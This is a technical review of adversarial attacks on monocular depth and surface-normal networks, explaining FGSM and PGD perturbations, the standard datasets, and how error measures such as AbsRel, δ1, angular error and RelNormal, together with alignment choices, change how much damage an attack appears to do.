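# Adversarial attacks on monocular depth and surface-normal estimators, and how the damage is measured

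## What depth and surface-normal networks predict, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance from the camera at every pixel of one ordinary image. Surface-normal estimation predicts the unit vector perpendicular to the visible surface at every pixel. For example, the normals of a floor point up and those of a wall point into the room. Neural networks now do both jobs, and robots, cars, augmented-reality software and 3D modelling tools use the results. Stereo cameras and depth sensors can measure the same geometry, but they add hardware and cost.

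An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to make a network's output wrong. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, where one can measure the damage by counting wrong labels. A depth or normal network returns hundreds of thousands of numbers per image, and a perturbation can change all of them slightly or a few of them a lot, so the damage depends on both how many values change and by how much.

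Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, trace the modern form of the depth task to a 2014 convolutional network by Eigen and colleagues. Networks of that generation worked only in the kind of scene they had trained on, so a model trained on living rooms was useless on a street. Current networks are foundation models, which are large, train on very varied data and work on almost any photograph. Depth Anything, for example, trained on 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled images.

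### Why one image does not settle the depth

A camera maps a point at sideways position X and depth Z to the image position u = f·X/Z, where f is the focal length. Multiplying every X and Z in the scene by the same number leaves u unchanged, so a doll's house at 30 centimetres and a full-size room at 6 metres can give the same picture. Differences in focal length can also make scenes with different depths look alike. Liu and colleagues rendered one room with two cameras that had different fields of view and positions, and the images looked similar even though the depths differed.

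Glass causes a different problem, because a pixel that shows a window also shows what lies behind it. For *One Scene, Two Depths*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 3,161 photographs with transparent surfaces, marked two points in each, and recorded which point is nearer, once for the glass and once for the background. In 1,378 of the pairs the two answers conflict, so no single depth map can satisfy both. Leading foundation models differed in which layer they reported. Scoring them against only one layer counts some valid answers as errors, even without an attack.

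A network gets past these ambiguities by learning which depths usually go with which image features. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, list the candidates from research on human vision: position in the image, occlusion, texture density, converging parallel lines, apparent size, shading, focus blur and the bluish haze over distant objects. Two of these give a distance by simple geometry. If an object has true height H and height h in the image, then

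Z = f·H/h.

If the camera is level at height Y above flat ground, and the object touches the ground at a distance y below the image centre, then

Z = f·Y/y.

Apparent size requires knowledge of the object. Vertical position requires only flat ground and a known camera pose.

To find out whether a network used an object's size or its position in the image, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of street images and pasted them back at simulated distances of up to three times the original. They tested MonoDepth, a well-known network at the time. Its distance estimates were about right when size and position changed together. When only the position changed, the estimates were still usable, but slightly too large and more scattered. Changing only the size had no effect on the estimated distance. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth estimated flat road surface in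 their place, but both appeared as obstacles once the researchers painted a shadow under them.

That was one network with one training set, and the models have changed since. In *DepthCues* (2024), Danier, Aygün and colleagues trained small classifiers and regressors on the internal features of 20 large vision models to test whether those features carry six of the human cues. Depth Anything V2 did best overall, but no model did consistently well on all six. Many current depth models build on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any depth labels. Even so, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found that DINOv2 has depth-related features, which fall into three main groups that respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. Such studies show that the information is present in the features, but they are weaker evidence than the pasted cars about what the final depth map depends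 on. The illusions in the *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* benchmark (2025) consistently misled the monocular models of that year, which also suggests that their depth maps depend on these cues.

### Metric depth, relative depth and disparity

Metric depth is distance in real units, usually metres. Relative depth leaves out the absolute scale, so if D is a valid prediction, α·D is too for any positive α. Many models also leave a constant offset open, making α·D + β equally valid, and their output is called affine-invariant depth. *Marigold* (Ke, Qu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion to predict this type of depth, and fine-tunes a related model for normals. Evaluators must fit the missing constants, a step called alignment, before they can compare such a prediction with measured depth.

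If a perturbation doubles every predicted depth, a metric model places a car at 40 metres when it is actually 20 metres away. The same change does no measurable harm to a relative model, because alignment removes it.

Disparity is the sideways shift of a point between the left and right images of a stereo pair. It equals f·b/Z, where f is the focal length, b the distance between the two cameras and Z the depth, so near objects have large disparity and the horizon has none. Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, made their network, MiDaS, predict disparity up to an unknown scale and shift so that they could train it on many sources at once. These included 3D films, for which b and the horizontal offset added by the studio are unknown. Their least-squares alignment picks the scale s and shift t that minimise the sum of (s·dᵢ + t − gᵢ)² over the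 pixels, where dᵢ is the predicted disparity and gᵢ the reference disparity.

Shifting every disparity by the same amount shifts different depths by different amounts. Two points at 2 and 4 metres have inverse depths of 0.5 and 0.25. Subtracting 0.125 from both changes the depths to 2.67 and 8 metres, so the farther point is now three times as distant as the nearer one instead of twice. A disparity model's predictions therefore need to be aligned before they are converted to depth, or the error figures will be meaningless.

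Metric models must determine the scale of a scene, and Liu and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Metric3D converts each image to a standard camera, which requires the true focal length. Depth Pro estimates the focal length from the image. MoGe-2 predicts the relative shape of the scene and a single global scale factor in separate branches.

### Normals and the slope of a depth map

A normal map holds three numbers per pixel, the components of a unit vector. Bae and Davison (2024) point out in *Rethinking Inductive Biases for Surface Normal Estimation* that the task has no scale ambiguity and that its outputs lie on a unit sphere. Only half of that sphere is possible at any pixel, because a surface that faces away from the camera is invisible. The useful cues overlap with those for depth. The vanishing point of a set of parallel edges gives their direction in space, and at the outline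 of a smooth object the normal is perpendicular to the line of sight.

Depth determines the normals. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *D2NT*, derive the relation by writing the surface around a point as a plane, substituting the camera equation for the sideways coordinates, and differentiating with respect to the pixel coordinates u and v. Write z for the depth at a pixel, z_u and z_v for its change per pixel to the right and downwards, f for the focal length (here equal in both directions) and (u₀, v₀) for the image centre. The normal then points along

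( −f·z_u, −f·z_v, z + (u − u₀)·z_u + (v − v₀)·z_v ).

Dividing by the length makes it a unit vector, and a change of sign, where necessary, turns it towards the camera.

Depth error measures how far a predicted surface has moved and normal error measures how far it has turned, so an attack can cause a large error in one and little or none in the other. If every depth doubles, all three components of the vector double and its direction stays the same, so metric depth is badly wrong but the implied normals don't change. A small depth error can also cause a large normal error. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels faces a wall 2 metres away, parallel to the image, and the predicted depth rises by 1 millimetre per pixel for ten pixels and then falls back. The depth is never wrong by more than a centimetre, or 0.5%, but where it is rising near the image centre, the vector is about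 (−0.5, 0, 2), which tilts the normal by 14 degrees.

Many networks are trained with an extra loss term that penalises disagreement between the predicted normals and the normals computed from the predicted depth. Others predict normals directly from the image, so nothing forces the depth and normal outputs to agree under attack.

### NYUv2, KITTI and Taskonomy

Three datasets recur in the attack literature. NYUv2 is the standard indoor one. According to *NYU Depth Dataset V2*, Silberman, Kohli and colleagues recorded its video in 464 indoor scenes in three cities, using the colour and depth cameras of a Microsoft Kinect. The dataset has 1,449 densely labelled pairs of colour and depth images and 407,024 unlabelled frames.

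KITTI consists of street scenes from a moving car, with depth from lidar, a scanner that times or compares laser reflections to measure distance. Liu and colleagues estimate that these measurements cover about 5 per cent of the pixels in an image. The KITTI depth benchmark merges scans from consecutive frames, which raises the share to about 30 per cent. Errors on KITTI are calculated only at pixels that have a measurement.

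The Taskonomy dataset contains more than 4.5 million indoor images of 537 buildings. Its geometry comes from 3D meshes aligned with the photographs. Each image has labels for many tasks, including depth and surface normals, which makes the dataset the natural choice for experiments on networks with several outputs.

Researchers compute the normals in these collections from the measured geometry, so noise in the measurements also affects the normals. Khoshelham and Oude Elberink (2012), in *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications*, found that the Kinect's random depth error grows with the square of the distance, from a few millimetres close up to about 4 centimetres at the maximum range of 5 metres. By the formula above, with the same 500-pixel focal length, a depth difference of 1 centimetre between neighbouring pixels at 5 metres would tilt the computed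 normal by 45 degrees.

The usual remedy is to fit a plane to a neighbourhood of points. This averages out much of the noise on walls and floors, but at the edge of an object some of the neighbours belong to a different surface and pull the fitted plane towards it. *Estimating and Exploiting the Aleatoric Uncertainty in Surface Normal Estimation* (Bae, Budvytis and Cipolla, 2021) shows that the standard NYUv2 normals are unreliable near object boundaries and on small structures. Feng and colleagues distrust such labels, so they test their method only on synthetic scenes. Angular error measured on NYUv2, with or without an attack, therefore includes some error from the labels.

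### The attack as a maximisation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, set out the problem in the form that most later work shares. Let x be the image, F the network, y the reference output and L a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the reference. The attacker looks for a perturbation p that solves

maximise L(F(x + p), y), subject to |pⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j.

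Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to increase it. The perturbation budget ε keeps the change hard to notice. A common value is 8/255, which lets each red, green and blue value change by at most 8 on its 0–255 scale. Van Dijk and de Croon also fooled a depth network by pasting a fridge into a road scene, but that change is easy to see.

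The one-step gradient-sign attack, or FGSM (fast gradient sign method), uses a single gradient. One backward pass through the network gives gⱼ, the rate at which the loss changes with each colour value. For small changes the loss rises by roughly the sum of gⱼ·pⱼ, and under the budget that sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(g).

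The predicted rise is ε times the sum of all |gⱼ|. A 640 by 480 colour image has 921,600 such values, so tiny changes add up.

The weakness of the single step is that the gradient holds only near the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

1. Add to every colour value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Run the network on the altered image and compute the loss against the reference.
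3. Propagate the loss back to the image to obtain the gradient for every colour value.
4. Move each value by a small step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
5. Reset any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid colour range to the end of that range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.

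With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, four steps in the same direction reach the limit ε, and further steps correct directions that turned out wrong. Zhang and colleagues used this iteration without the random start, as well as a variant with momentum, which accumulates past gradients to steady the direction. On KITTI, they raised the root-mean-square depth error of networks of that period to as much as ten times its original value.

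The usual loss for depth is L1, the mean of |Dᵢ − Rᵢ| over the pixels that have a reference, where Dᵢ is the predicted depth and Rᵢ is the reference depth. Its derivative with respect to Dᵢ has the same size at every such pixel, and is positive where the prediction is too far and negative where it is too near. Each attack step therefore tends to enlarge existing errors, and a pixel that is off by 1 centimetre has the same weight as one that is off by 10 metres.

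A common loss for surface normals is one minus the dot product of the predicted and reference vectors, averaged over pixels. For unit vectors, each pixel's loss equals 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for opposite directions. It is also half the squared distance between the vectors, as Bae, Budvytis and Cipolla note for training. Its derivative with respect to θ is sin θ, which is close to zero for accurate pixels and largest at 90 degrees. An attack on this loss therefore starts mainly with pixels that are already badly wrong, unlike an attack on an L1 depth loss.

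An attacker without ground truth can use the clean prediction, the network's own output on the unaltered image, as the reference y and try to move the output away from it. This attack needs the random start. At the unaltered image the error is exactly zero, so both losses have zero gradient (software sets the derivative of |0| to 0 by convention) and neither FGSM nor PGD would take a first step.

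### What the attacker wants and knows

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to cause any large error, as in the maximisation above. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong output, so they replace y with the desired depth or normal map and minimise the loss instead. For example, Zhang and colleagues set the target depth of one car to 100 metres and kept the rest of the scene at its true depth.

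A per-image attack computes a separate perturbation for each image. A universal attack computes one perturbation that raises the average loss over a set of training images, then adds it to images outside that set. This is useful when the attacker has no time to run PGD on each camera frame, but it causes a smaller error on most images than a per-image attack does.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, though some methods send the network many trial images and use its outputs to construct the perturbation. A transfer attack is a black-box attack that computes the perturbation on a substitute network and applies it to the target, in the hope that it will cause errors there too.

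## The error measures for depth and for surface normals

Researchers usually summarise an attack on an image classifier by its fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes. For a depth or normal map, they measure how far the prediction is from a reference map. They can do this in several ways, and an attack that looks severe by one measure can look mild by another.

### Absolute error, RMSE, AbsRel and δ1

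Let Dᵢ be the predicted depth at pixel i, Rᵢ the reference depth, and N the number of pixels that have a reference. Absolute error is the mean difference in metres:

absolute error = (1/N)·Σ |Dᵢ − Rᵢ|

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the differences before averaging them, which gives large errors more weight:

RMSE = √( (1/N)·Σ (Dᵢ − Rᵢ)² )

Absolute error and RMSE both start at 0 and have no upper limit. RMSE is never smaller than absolute error, and the two are equal only when every pixel is off by the same amount. *Good Token Hunting* (2026), a paper on networks for 3D reconstruction, warns that distant regions can dominate RMSE. A 10% error is 20 centimetres at 2 metres but 4 metres at 40 metres.

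Relative error (AbsRel) divides each difference by the true depth, so the same error in metres counts for more on a near surface:

AbsRel = (1/N)·Σ |Dᵢ − Rᵢ| / Rᵢ

Absolute relative error has no unit, and papers give it as either a fraction or a percentage. A less common variant, squared relative error, divides the squared difference by the true depth. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023) reports this variant along with the other measures in this list.

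Threshold accuracy (δ1) counts the pixels where the prediction is roughly right:

δ1 = share of pixels with max(Dᵢ/Rᵢ, Rᵢ/Dᵢ) < 1.25

A pixel passes if its predicted depth is between 80% and 125% of the true depth. The measure is the percentage of pixels that pass, so higher is better. A pixel whose ratio of predicted to true depth rises from 1.24 to 1.26 lowers the score as much as one whose ratio rises from 1 to 50. An attack cannot lower the score further by changing a pixel that was already off by a factor of 1.3.

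δ1 has no universal chance level, since the score of an uninformative prediction depends on the depths in the scene. Suppose the true depths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10 metres, and a network returns the same middling depth everywhere. The passing band then covers 2·ln 1.25 out of a total width of ln 10, so about 19% of pixels pass. For a street with depths from 1 to 80 metres, the figure is about 10%. If δ1 falls well below such a level, the attack has done more than erase the information in the depth map: it has moved depths systematically away from their true values.

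### Two errors on the same four points

For example, four points might have true depths of 2, 4, 10 and 40 metres. One faulty prediction adds 2 metres to every depth, giving 4, 6, 12 and 42. Another multiplies every depth by 1.2, giving 2.4, 4.8, 12 and 48.

| Prediction | Absolute error | RMSE | AbsRel | δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every depth plus 2 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 0.44 | 50% |
| Every depth times 1.2 | 2.8 m | 4.1 m | 0.20 | 100% |

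The multiplied depths are worse by absolute error and RMSE, mainly because the farthest point is now off by 8 metres. The added 2 metres are worse by AbsRel and δ1, because they double the nearest depth and raise the next one by half. They are also more dangerous for a robot that has to stop short of an obstacle 2 metres away, though a surveyor measuring a street might prefer them to the multiplied depths.

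The ranking of real networks can also depend on the error measure. Sinodinos and Armanfard (2022), in *Attentive Task Interaction Network for Multi-Task Learning*, trained several multi-task networks on NYUv2 and scored them on the same images. MTAN had a lower absolute error than PAD-Net (0.615 against 0.639) but a higher relative error (0.269 against 0.267). These gaps are small, but so are many of the gaps between competing attacks or defences.

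### AbsRel has no limit when depth is too large

If a network underestimates a depth, the pixel contributes 1 − Dᵢ/Rᵢ to AbsRel, which is always below 1 because predicted depths are positive. If the network overestimates the depth by a factor of k, the pixel contributes k − 1, which can be as large as the network's output range allows. AbsRel is 0.9 when every predicted depth is a tenth of the reference depth and 9 when every predicted depth is ten times the reference, while δ1 is 0% in both cases.

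An attacker who wants a high AbsRel should therefore make near surfaces look far away. If a perturbation moves the predicted depth of a car from 5 metres to 50, each of the car's pixels contributes 9. If it instead creates a phantom obstacle at 5 metres where the road is clear for 50, each pixel contributes only 0.9. Either mistake could cause an accident, and the absolute error is 45 metres in both. RMSE computed on the logarithms of the depths is also the same for both, because it depends only on the ratio between prediction and truth, and both predictions are off by a factor of ten.

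Many evaluations cap the predicted depth, which limits AbsRel, but the limit for each point depends strongly on its true depth. With a cap of 80 metres, a point at a true depth of 2 metres can have a relative error of up to 39, while a point at 40 metres can have at most 1.

A few pixels can dominate the average even without an attack. In *Depth Pro 2*, Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026) compared their new metric depth model with ten others on DIODE, a dataset of indoor and outdoor laser scans. With the true focal length supplied, their model had the best δ1, 74.2%, but the worst AbsRel, 2.418; the next-worst was 0.801. They traced most of the error to a small number of pixels around bare branches, where the laser had recorded the branch and the model predicted sky. The evaluation set those pixels to its maximum depth. If a branch were 5 metres away and the maximum were 5 kilometres, one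 such pixel in 500 would add about 2 to AbsRel and lower δ1 by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Combining the two measures doesn't remove the problem. *RoboDepth* (2023), a benchmark of depth estimation under bad weather and image corruption, averages them into one score:

depth error = (AbsRel − δ1 + 1)/2, with δ1 as a fraction.

On the DIODE figures above, AbsRel, the unbounded half of the formula, determines the result. Depth Pro 2 would score 1.34, and UniK3D, with the second-best δ1 (72.2%) and an AbsRel of 0.497, would score 0.39.

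### What alignment removes from the error

The alignment that relative depth models require removes part of the damage from the score, and how much it removes depends on the method.

Scale alignment multiplies the whole prediction by one number s. The least-squares choice is

s = Σ Dᵢ·Rᵢ / Σ Dᵢ².

In the four-point example, s = 1/1.2 restores the multiplied depths exactly, so all their errors fall to zero. Scale alignment doesn't correct the prediction with 2 metres added, which still has an AbsRel of 0.35 and a δ1 of 50%. Another common choice for s is the median true depth divided by the median predicted depth, which gives that same prediction an AbsRel of 0.24 and a δ1 of 75%.

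Scale-and-shift alignment fits s·Dᵢ + t. If the evaluator fits this directly to depth, the added 2 metres disappear too, and both faulty predictions count as perfect. But many models predict disparity, and for these the evaluator fits the constants to inverse depth, as Ranftl and colleagues did for MiDaS, and then inverts the result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDepth*, also replace any fitted value below a tiny positive number with that number before inverting it. If the four points with 2 metres added are converted to inverse depth and aligned this way, the first three come out at about 2.1, 3.4 and 8.4 metres, all within the δ1 threshold. The fourth and farthest point becomes an extreme outlier, although alignment on depth would have removed its error. Its fitted inverse depth is slightly negative, so after the replacement it ends up at the maximum depth the evaluation allows.

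Alignment also limits how much damage an error measure can show. A least-squares fit on depth can always set s = 0 and t to the mean true depth, so the aligned RMSE can never exceed the standard deviation of the true depths (15.3 metres for the four points), even if the attack turns the prediction into noise. Unless the evaluator restricts s to positive values, the fit can also use a negative scale, and a perturbation that exactly reversed near and far would then result in zero error.

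The opposite can happen when an attack affects only a small area. Suppose a prediction is perfect except that it places the 2-metre point at 100 metres. Without alignment, δ1 is 75%, which correctly reflects that three of the four points are right. Least-squares scale alignment reduces the outlier's error by setting s = 0.16, but this also shrinks the three correct depths to about a sixth of their true values. δ1 falls to 0%, while AbsRel improves from 12.25 to 2.42.

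Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *BenchDepth*, used simulated maps to show how aligning a prediction to the truth can distort its score. They used a 500 by 500 grid of random depths as both truth and prediction, then added errors to a square in one corner of the prediction. As they shrank the square, they enlarged the errors to keep the total disturbance about the same. Without alignment, δ1 rose as the square shrank, as it should, since fewer pixels were wrong. With least-squares alignment, δ1 changed in a completely different way, because a few huge values distorted the fit for every other pixel. RANSAC, a fitting method that detects and ignores outliers, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A patch attack that corrupts one small region could therefore appear to have ruined the whole depth map.

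In another simulation, Li and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength to a correct map, once as depth and once as disparity. Aligning in disparity space gave better scores than aligning in depth space when the noise was weak, and worse scores when it was strong. They also note that some papers align the output of metric models before scoring it, while others compare it directly with the ground truth. Two robustness figures for the same network are comparable only if they use the same alignment, in the same space, with the same depth cap.

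### Angular error and its thresholds

Normals need no alignment for scale. If nᵢ is the predicted unit normal and mᵢ the true one, the angular error at pixel i is

θᵢ = arccos(nᵢ · mᵢ).

The angular error θᵢ between the predicted and true normals at pixel i ranges from 0° for identical directions to 180° for opposite ones. Papers report the mean and median of θᵢ over pixels, and within-t° accuracy, which is the percentage of pixels with θᵢ < t°, for t = 11.25, 22.5 and 30. Higher percentages are better.

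When a network returns only normals that face the camera, an attacker cannot cause a full 180° error. If the true normal makes an angle φ with the line from the surface to the camera, the largest possible error is 90° + φ. This limit is 90° for a wall that faces the camera squarely and approaches 180° for a floor that stretches into the distance.

The mean error alone does not distinguish severe damage in a small area from mild damage everywhere. Suppose an attack turns the normals by 90° at 20% of the pixels and leaves the rest with an error of 5°. The mean is 0.2 · 90 + 0.8 · 5 = 22°. An attack that causes an error of 22° at every pixel gives the same mean, but the other figures are very different.

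| Errors | Mean | Median | Within 11.25° | Within 22.5° | Within 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° at 20% of pixels, 5° elsewhere | 22° | 5° | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 22° everywhere | 22° | 22° | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The concentrated error scores better at the strictest threshold, and the uniform error scores better at the two looser ones. The median does not reflect the 90° errors, and would not until they covered half the image. In the NYUv2 results of Sinodinos and Armanfard, MTAN had a lower mean error than PAD-Net (31.6° against 33.1°), but PAD-Net had slightly more pixels within 11.25° (19.4% against 18.7%).

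Unlike depth, normals have a chance level that one can calculate without knowing the scene. Suppose a network returns directions at random, spread evenly over the whole sphere. For every direction at an angle θ from the true normal, the opposite direction is equally likely and lies at 180° − θ, so the mean error is 90°. The directions within t of the true normal form a cap on the unit sphere with area 2π(1 − cos t), out of a total area of 4π. The chance of landing in it is

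(1 − cos t)/2,

which gives 1.0% for 11.25°, 3.8% for 22.5° and 6.7% for 30°.

Random guesses score better if the network returns only directions that face the camera. On a wall that faces the camera squarely, random directions from the visible half of the sphere have a mean error of one radian, or 57°, and the three shares double to 1.9%, 7.6% and 13.4%. On surfaces seen edge-on, the figures are the same as for the whole sphere. A mean error of 60° to 90° after an attack therefore suggests that little of the original information remains. A mean well above 90° would require the attack to turn normals systematically away from their true directions.

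Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, measured a model near this level. They asked three image-editing models to paint normal maps for the 654 NYUv2 test images, without training them for the task. The best, FireRed-Image-Edit, had a mean error of 17.7° and a median of 11.1°, with 51.6%, 76.4% and 83.4% of pixels within the three thresholds. LongCat-Image-Edit often painted a stylised picture instead of a normal map. Its mean error was 67.9° and its median 64.3°, with 3.2%, 10.2% and 15.9% of pixels within the thresholds. These results are close to those for random camera-facing directions, even though the scoring gave the model a small advantage. For each model, the researchers tried all 48 ways of assigning and flipping the three axes on five images and kept the best.

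The gap between the mean and the median for FireRed-Image-Edit is typical. Most pixels are fairly accurate, and a minority with large errors pulls up the mean. An attack can raise the mean by enlarging that minority, so the median and the share of pixels with errors below 11.25° are better evidence that it has also damaged the accurate pixels.

### Bumps that depth measures barely register

Depth measures compare pixels one at a time, so they can miss errors in the shape of a surface. If the rise and fall of one centimetre repeats across the wall from the earlier example, 2 metres away, AbsRel is about 0.0025 and δ1 is 100%, so the prediction is nearly perfect by either measure. But the normals computed from that depth are off by roughly 14°, and the wall looks corrugated in 3D.

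Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, tested how well depth error measures match what people notice. They distorted the true depth of 95 computer-generated scenes, 56 indoors and 39 in nature. Some distortions rotated all the surfaces, moved a foreground object relative to its background, or changed the depth along with the focal length. Others blurred the edges of objects, applied a scale and shift to depth or disparity, or added fine or broad bumps to smooth surfaces. The researchers applied each distortion at six or more strengths, producing 5,320 distorted depth maps.

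Human judges then looked at a photograph and one depth map, and said whether the map was correct. The usual ways of displaying depth can hide defects, because the photograph's texture makes a rippled wall look flat. The researchers therefore also showed the surface without texture, lit from several directions, and with contour lines drawn across it. They collected judgements on 315 depth maps and rejected judges who scored below 70% on maps with known answers.

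For each type of distortion, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to a measure's response as the distortion grew, and took the curve's slope at zero distortion. They did the same for the share of judges who rejected the map, then divided one slope by the other to get what they call an exchange rate. A measure that agreed perfectly with the judges would have the same exchange rate, set to 1, for every distortion.

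They tested nine measures, most with several kinds of alignment. These included AbsRel, δ1, RMSE, versions of RMSE on logarithmic depth, a measure of whether pairs of points are in the right order, and a score for the sharpness of object edges. None responded to bumps nearly as strongly as people did. For AbsRel without alignment, the exchange rate was 0.00 for fine bumps and 0.01 for broad ones, and for δ1 it was 0.00 for both. The edge score did best, at 0.13 for fine bumps and 0.20 for broad ones. People also noticed when a scale and shift had flattened or stretched a scene, but measures that fit the scale and shift first exclude that distortion by design.

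To fill the gap, Wu and colleagues proposed RelNormal, which compares the angles between pairs of nearby surface patches. If n_p and n_q are the normals of two patches computed from the predicted depth, and m_p and m_q those computed from the true depth, then

RelNormal = (1/π) · mean over pairs of | ∠(n_p, n_q) − ∠(m_p, m_q) |,

with angles in radians. The result lies between 0 and 1. If two walls meet at 90° and the prediction has them meeting at 108°, a pair with one patch on each wall contributes 0.1. The procedure picks a pixel, then a second one within a neighbourhood of radius 32, repeats this about a million times, and averages over four image resolutions.

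RelNormal had exchange rates of 1.70 for fine bumps and 1.28 for broad ones, so it was more sensitive to them than people were. But turning every normal in the scene by the same 30° leaves the angles between patches unchanged, so RelNormal stays at 0 while the mean angular error is 30°. RelNormal is also poor at detecting an attack that shifts a car along the road, because its exchange rate for moving a foreground object relative to the background was only 0.03.

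Wu and colleagues also combined RelNormal with four existing measures, choosing the weights to match human judgement as closely as possible. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of sensitivity as people, this combination, SAWA-H, scored 0.97. RelNormal alone scored 0.87, the edge score 0.81, AbsRel 0.72 and δ1 0.71. The best combination without RelNormal scored 0.88. The researchers claim only that SAWA-H is closer to human judgement, not that it is a better measure in general.

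All these figures come from small distortions of true depth in synthetic scenes. An attack can cause much larger errors, for which the slopes at zero may no longer apply. The finding about bumps matters most for weak attacks and for defended networks, where δ1 may hardly change. There, normals computed from the predicted depth would show damage that the depth measures miss.

### Depth errors that matter for camera pose

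Depth maps can also be judged by how well they work in another task. *Depth2Pose* (2026) uses them to estimate relative camera pose, the rotation and direction of movement between two photographs of the same scene. A matching program finds points that appear in both images, the network supplies a depth for each point, and a geometric solver computes the pose from the points and depths. The pose error is the larger of the rotation error and the error in the direction of movement. The final score is the share of image pairs with an error below a threshold, averaged over thresholds up to 10°, so 100% would mean perfect poses.

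The researchers tested twelve depth models on four existing datasets. Models with a higher δ1 generally gave better poses, but AbsRel was not strongly related to either δ1 or pose quality. Depth Pro, the predecessor of Depth Pro 2, had a δ1 of 86.4% and an AbsRel of 208%. UniDepth had almost the same δ1, 86.5%, with an AbsRel of 13%. Their pose scores were nearly identical, at 79.7% and 79.5%, even though Depth Pro's AbsRel was 16 times as high.

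*Depth2Pose* attributes Depth Pro's huge AbsRel to an unknown shift in its predictions, because fitting a shift as well as a scale reduced it to 38%. But the same fit lowered δ1 from 86% to 81%, and a few pixels at enormous depths, like the sky around the branches in the DIODE images, would explain both changes better. If a shift had spoiled the whole map, fitting it should have raised δ1, as it did from 74% to 86% for a version of Depth Anything 3 that does leave the shift undetermined.

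Even δ1 tracks the pose score imperfectly. *Depth2Pose* found that Pi3 produced poses almost as good as those of MoGe-2 (82.0% against 82.7%) despite a lower δ1 (87.9% against 90.6%). Many of the depth errors were in areas such as blank ceilings, where the matching program finds no points. The researchers suspect that the overall correlation partly reflects how closely the four datasets resemble the models' training data. On 24 new scenes of statues and vegetation, the ranking of the models changed considerably.

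The pose test measures depth imperfectly because the solver can recover much of the pose from the matched points alone. A standard solver that used no depth scored 84.0%, better than any of the twelve models in the main comparison. Accurate depths computed from the known camera positions raised the score to 90.7%, so good depth does help. To make the result depend more on depth, the researchers also ran a version of the solver that judges candidate poses only by how well the points and their depths project into the other image. Scores fell for every model, to 72.2% for MoGe-2 and 61.9% for Depth Pro.

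The location of the errors an attack causes matters as well as their size. A perturbation that distorts a blank ceiling could lower δ1 considerably and leave a pose estimate intact. One that changes the depth only at the matched points used to estimate pose might damage the estimate but barely lower δ1, since those points cover a tiny share of the image.

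## When an attack on a continuous output counts as a success

A classifier gives each image one label, and an attack either changes that label or does not. The fooling rate, which Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) use in their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, is the percentage of images whose label changes, so it cannot exceed 100%. Accuracy under attack is the percentage of images that the classifier still labels correctly, so it cannot fall below 0%.

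A classifier computes a score for every category and returns the category with the highest one. The label changes only when another category's score becomes the highest, which happens at the decision boundary. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* that a perturbation with a large effect on the scores may push the image further from the boundary, leaving the label unchanged.

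Regression, the prediction of continuous quantities such as depth, has no class boundary that an attack must cross to succeed. Almost every perturbation changes the predicted depth of a wall at least slightly. If any change counted as a success, an attack that shifted the prediction by a tenth of a millimetre would have a fooling rate of 100%, and so would random noise. Evaluators therefore have to choose how large an error must be to count as a success.

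Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, tried to derive that size from data. They worked with tables of numbers, such as Boston house prices with 13 explanatory variables, where a change in the input can rightly change the answer. Ideally, a network's output should change no more than the true function does. The true function is unknown, so they find each training example's nearest neighbour and use the difference between the two correct answers as the tolerance. Their training method penalises only changes larger than this.

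This rule doesn't carry over well to images. Two photographs with similar pixel values can show scenes at different depths. Adding noise of 8/255 to a photograph of a wall doesn't move the wall, so the correct change in its predicted depth is zero. Depth evaluations need a tolerance only because no useful network keeps its predictions exactly constant under such noise.

### Four criteria and what they miss

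The simplest criterion is the average error under attack. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, note that adversarial attacks on regression have no formal definition. They look for the perturbation within the budget that causes the largest loss, and report the RMSE. In one test, the best network for estimating age from face photographs had an RMSE of about 8.7 years on clean images and 10.8 years after a one-step attack with a budget of 1/255.

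An average needs no threshold, but like the mean angular error, it doesn't show whether the attack damaged most outputs slightly or a few severely.

Another option is to count the outputs whose error exceeds a threshold, much as δ1 and within-30° accuracy apply a threshold to each pixel. Like a fooling rate, the resulting fraction lies between 0 and 1, but it can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose attack A adds 1 metre to the mean depth error of each of ten images, while attack B adds 15 metres to one image and nothing to the other nine. If the threshold is 0.5 metres of added error, A succeeds on all ten images and B on one. If it is 2 metres, A succeeds on none and B still succeeds on one. Averaged over the ten images, B adds more error than A, 1.5 metres compared with 1.

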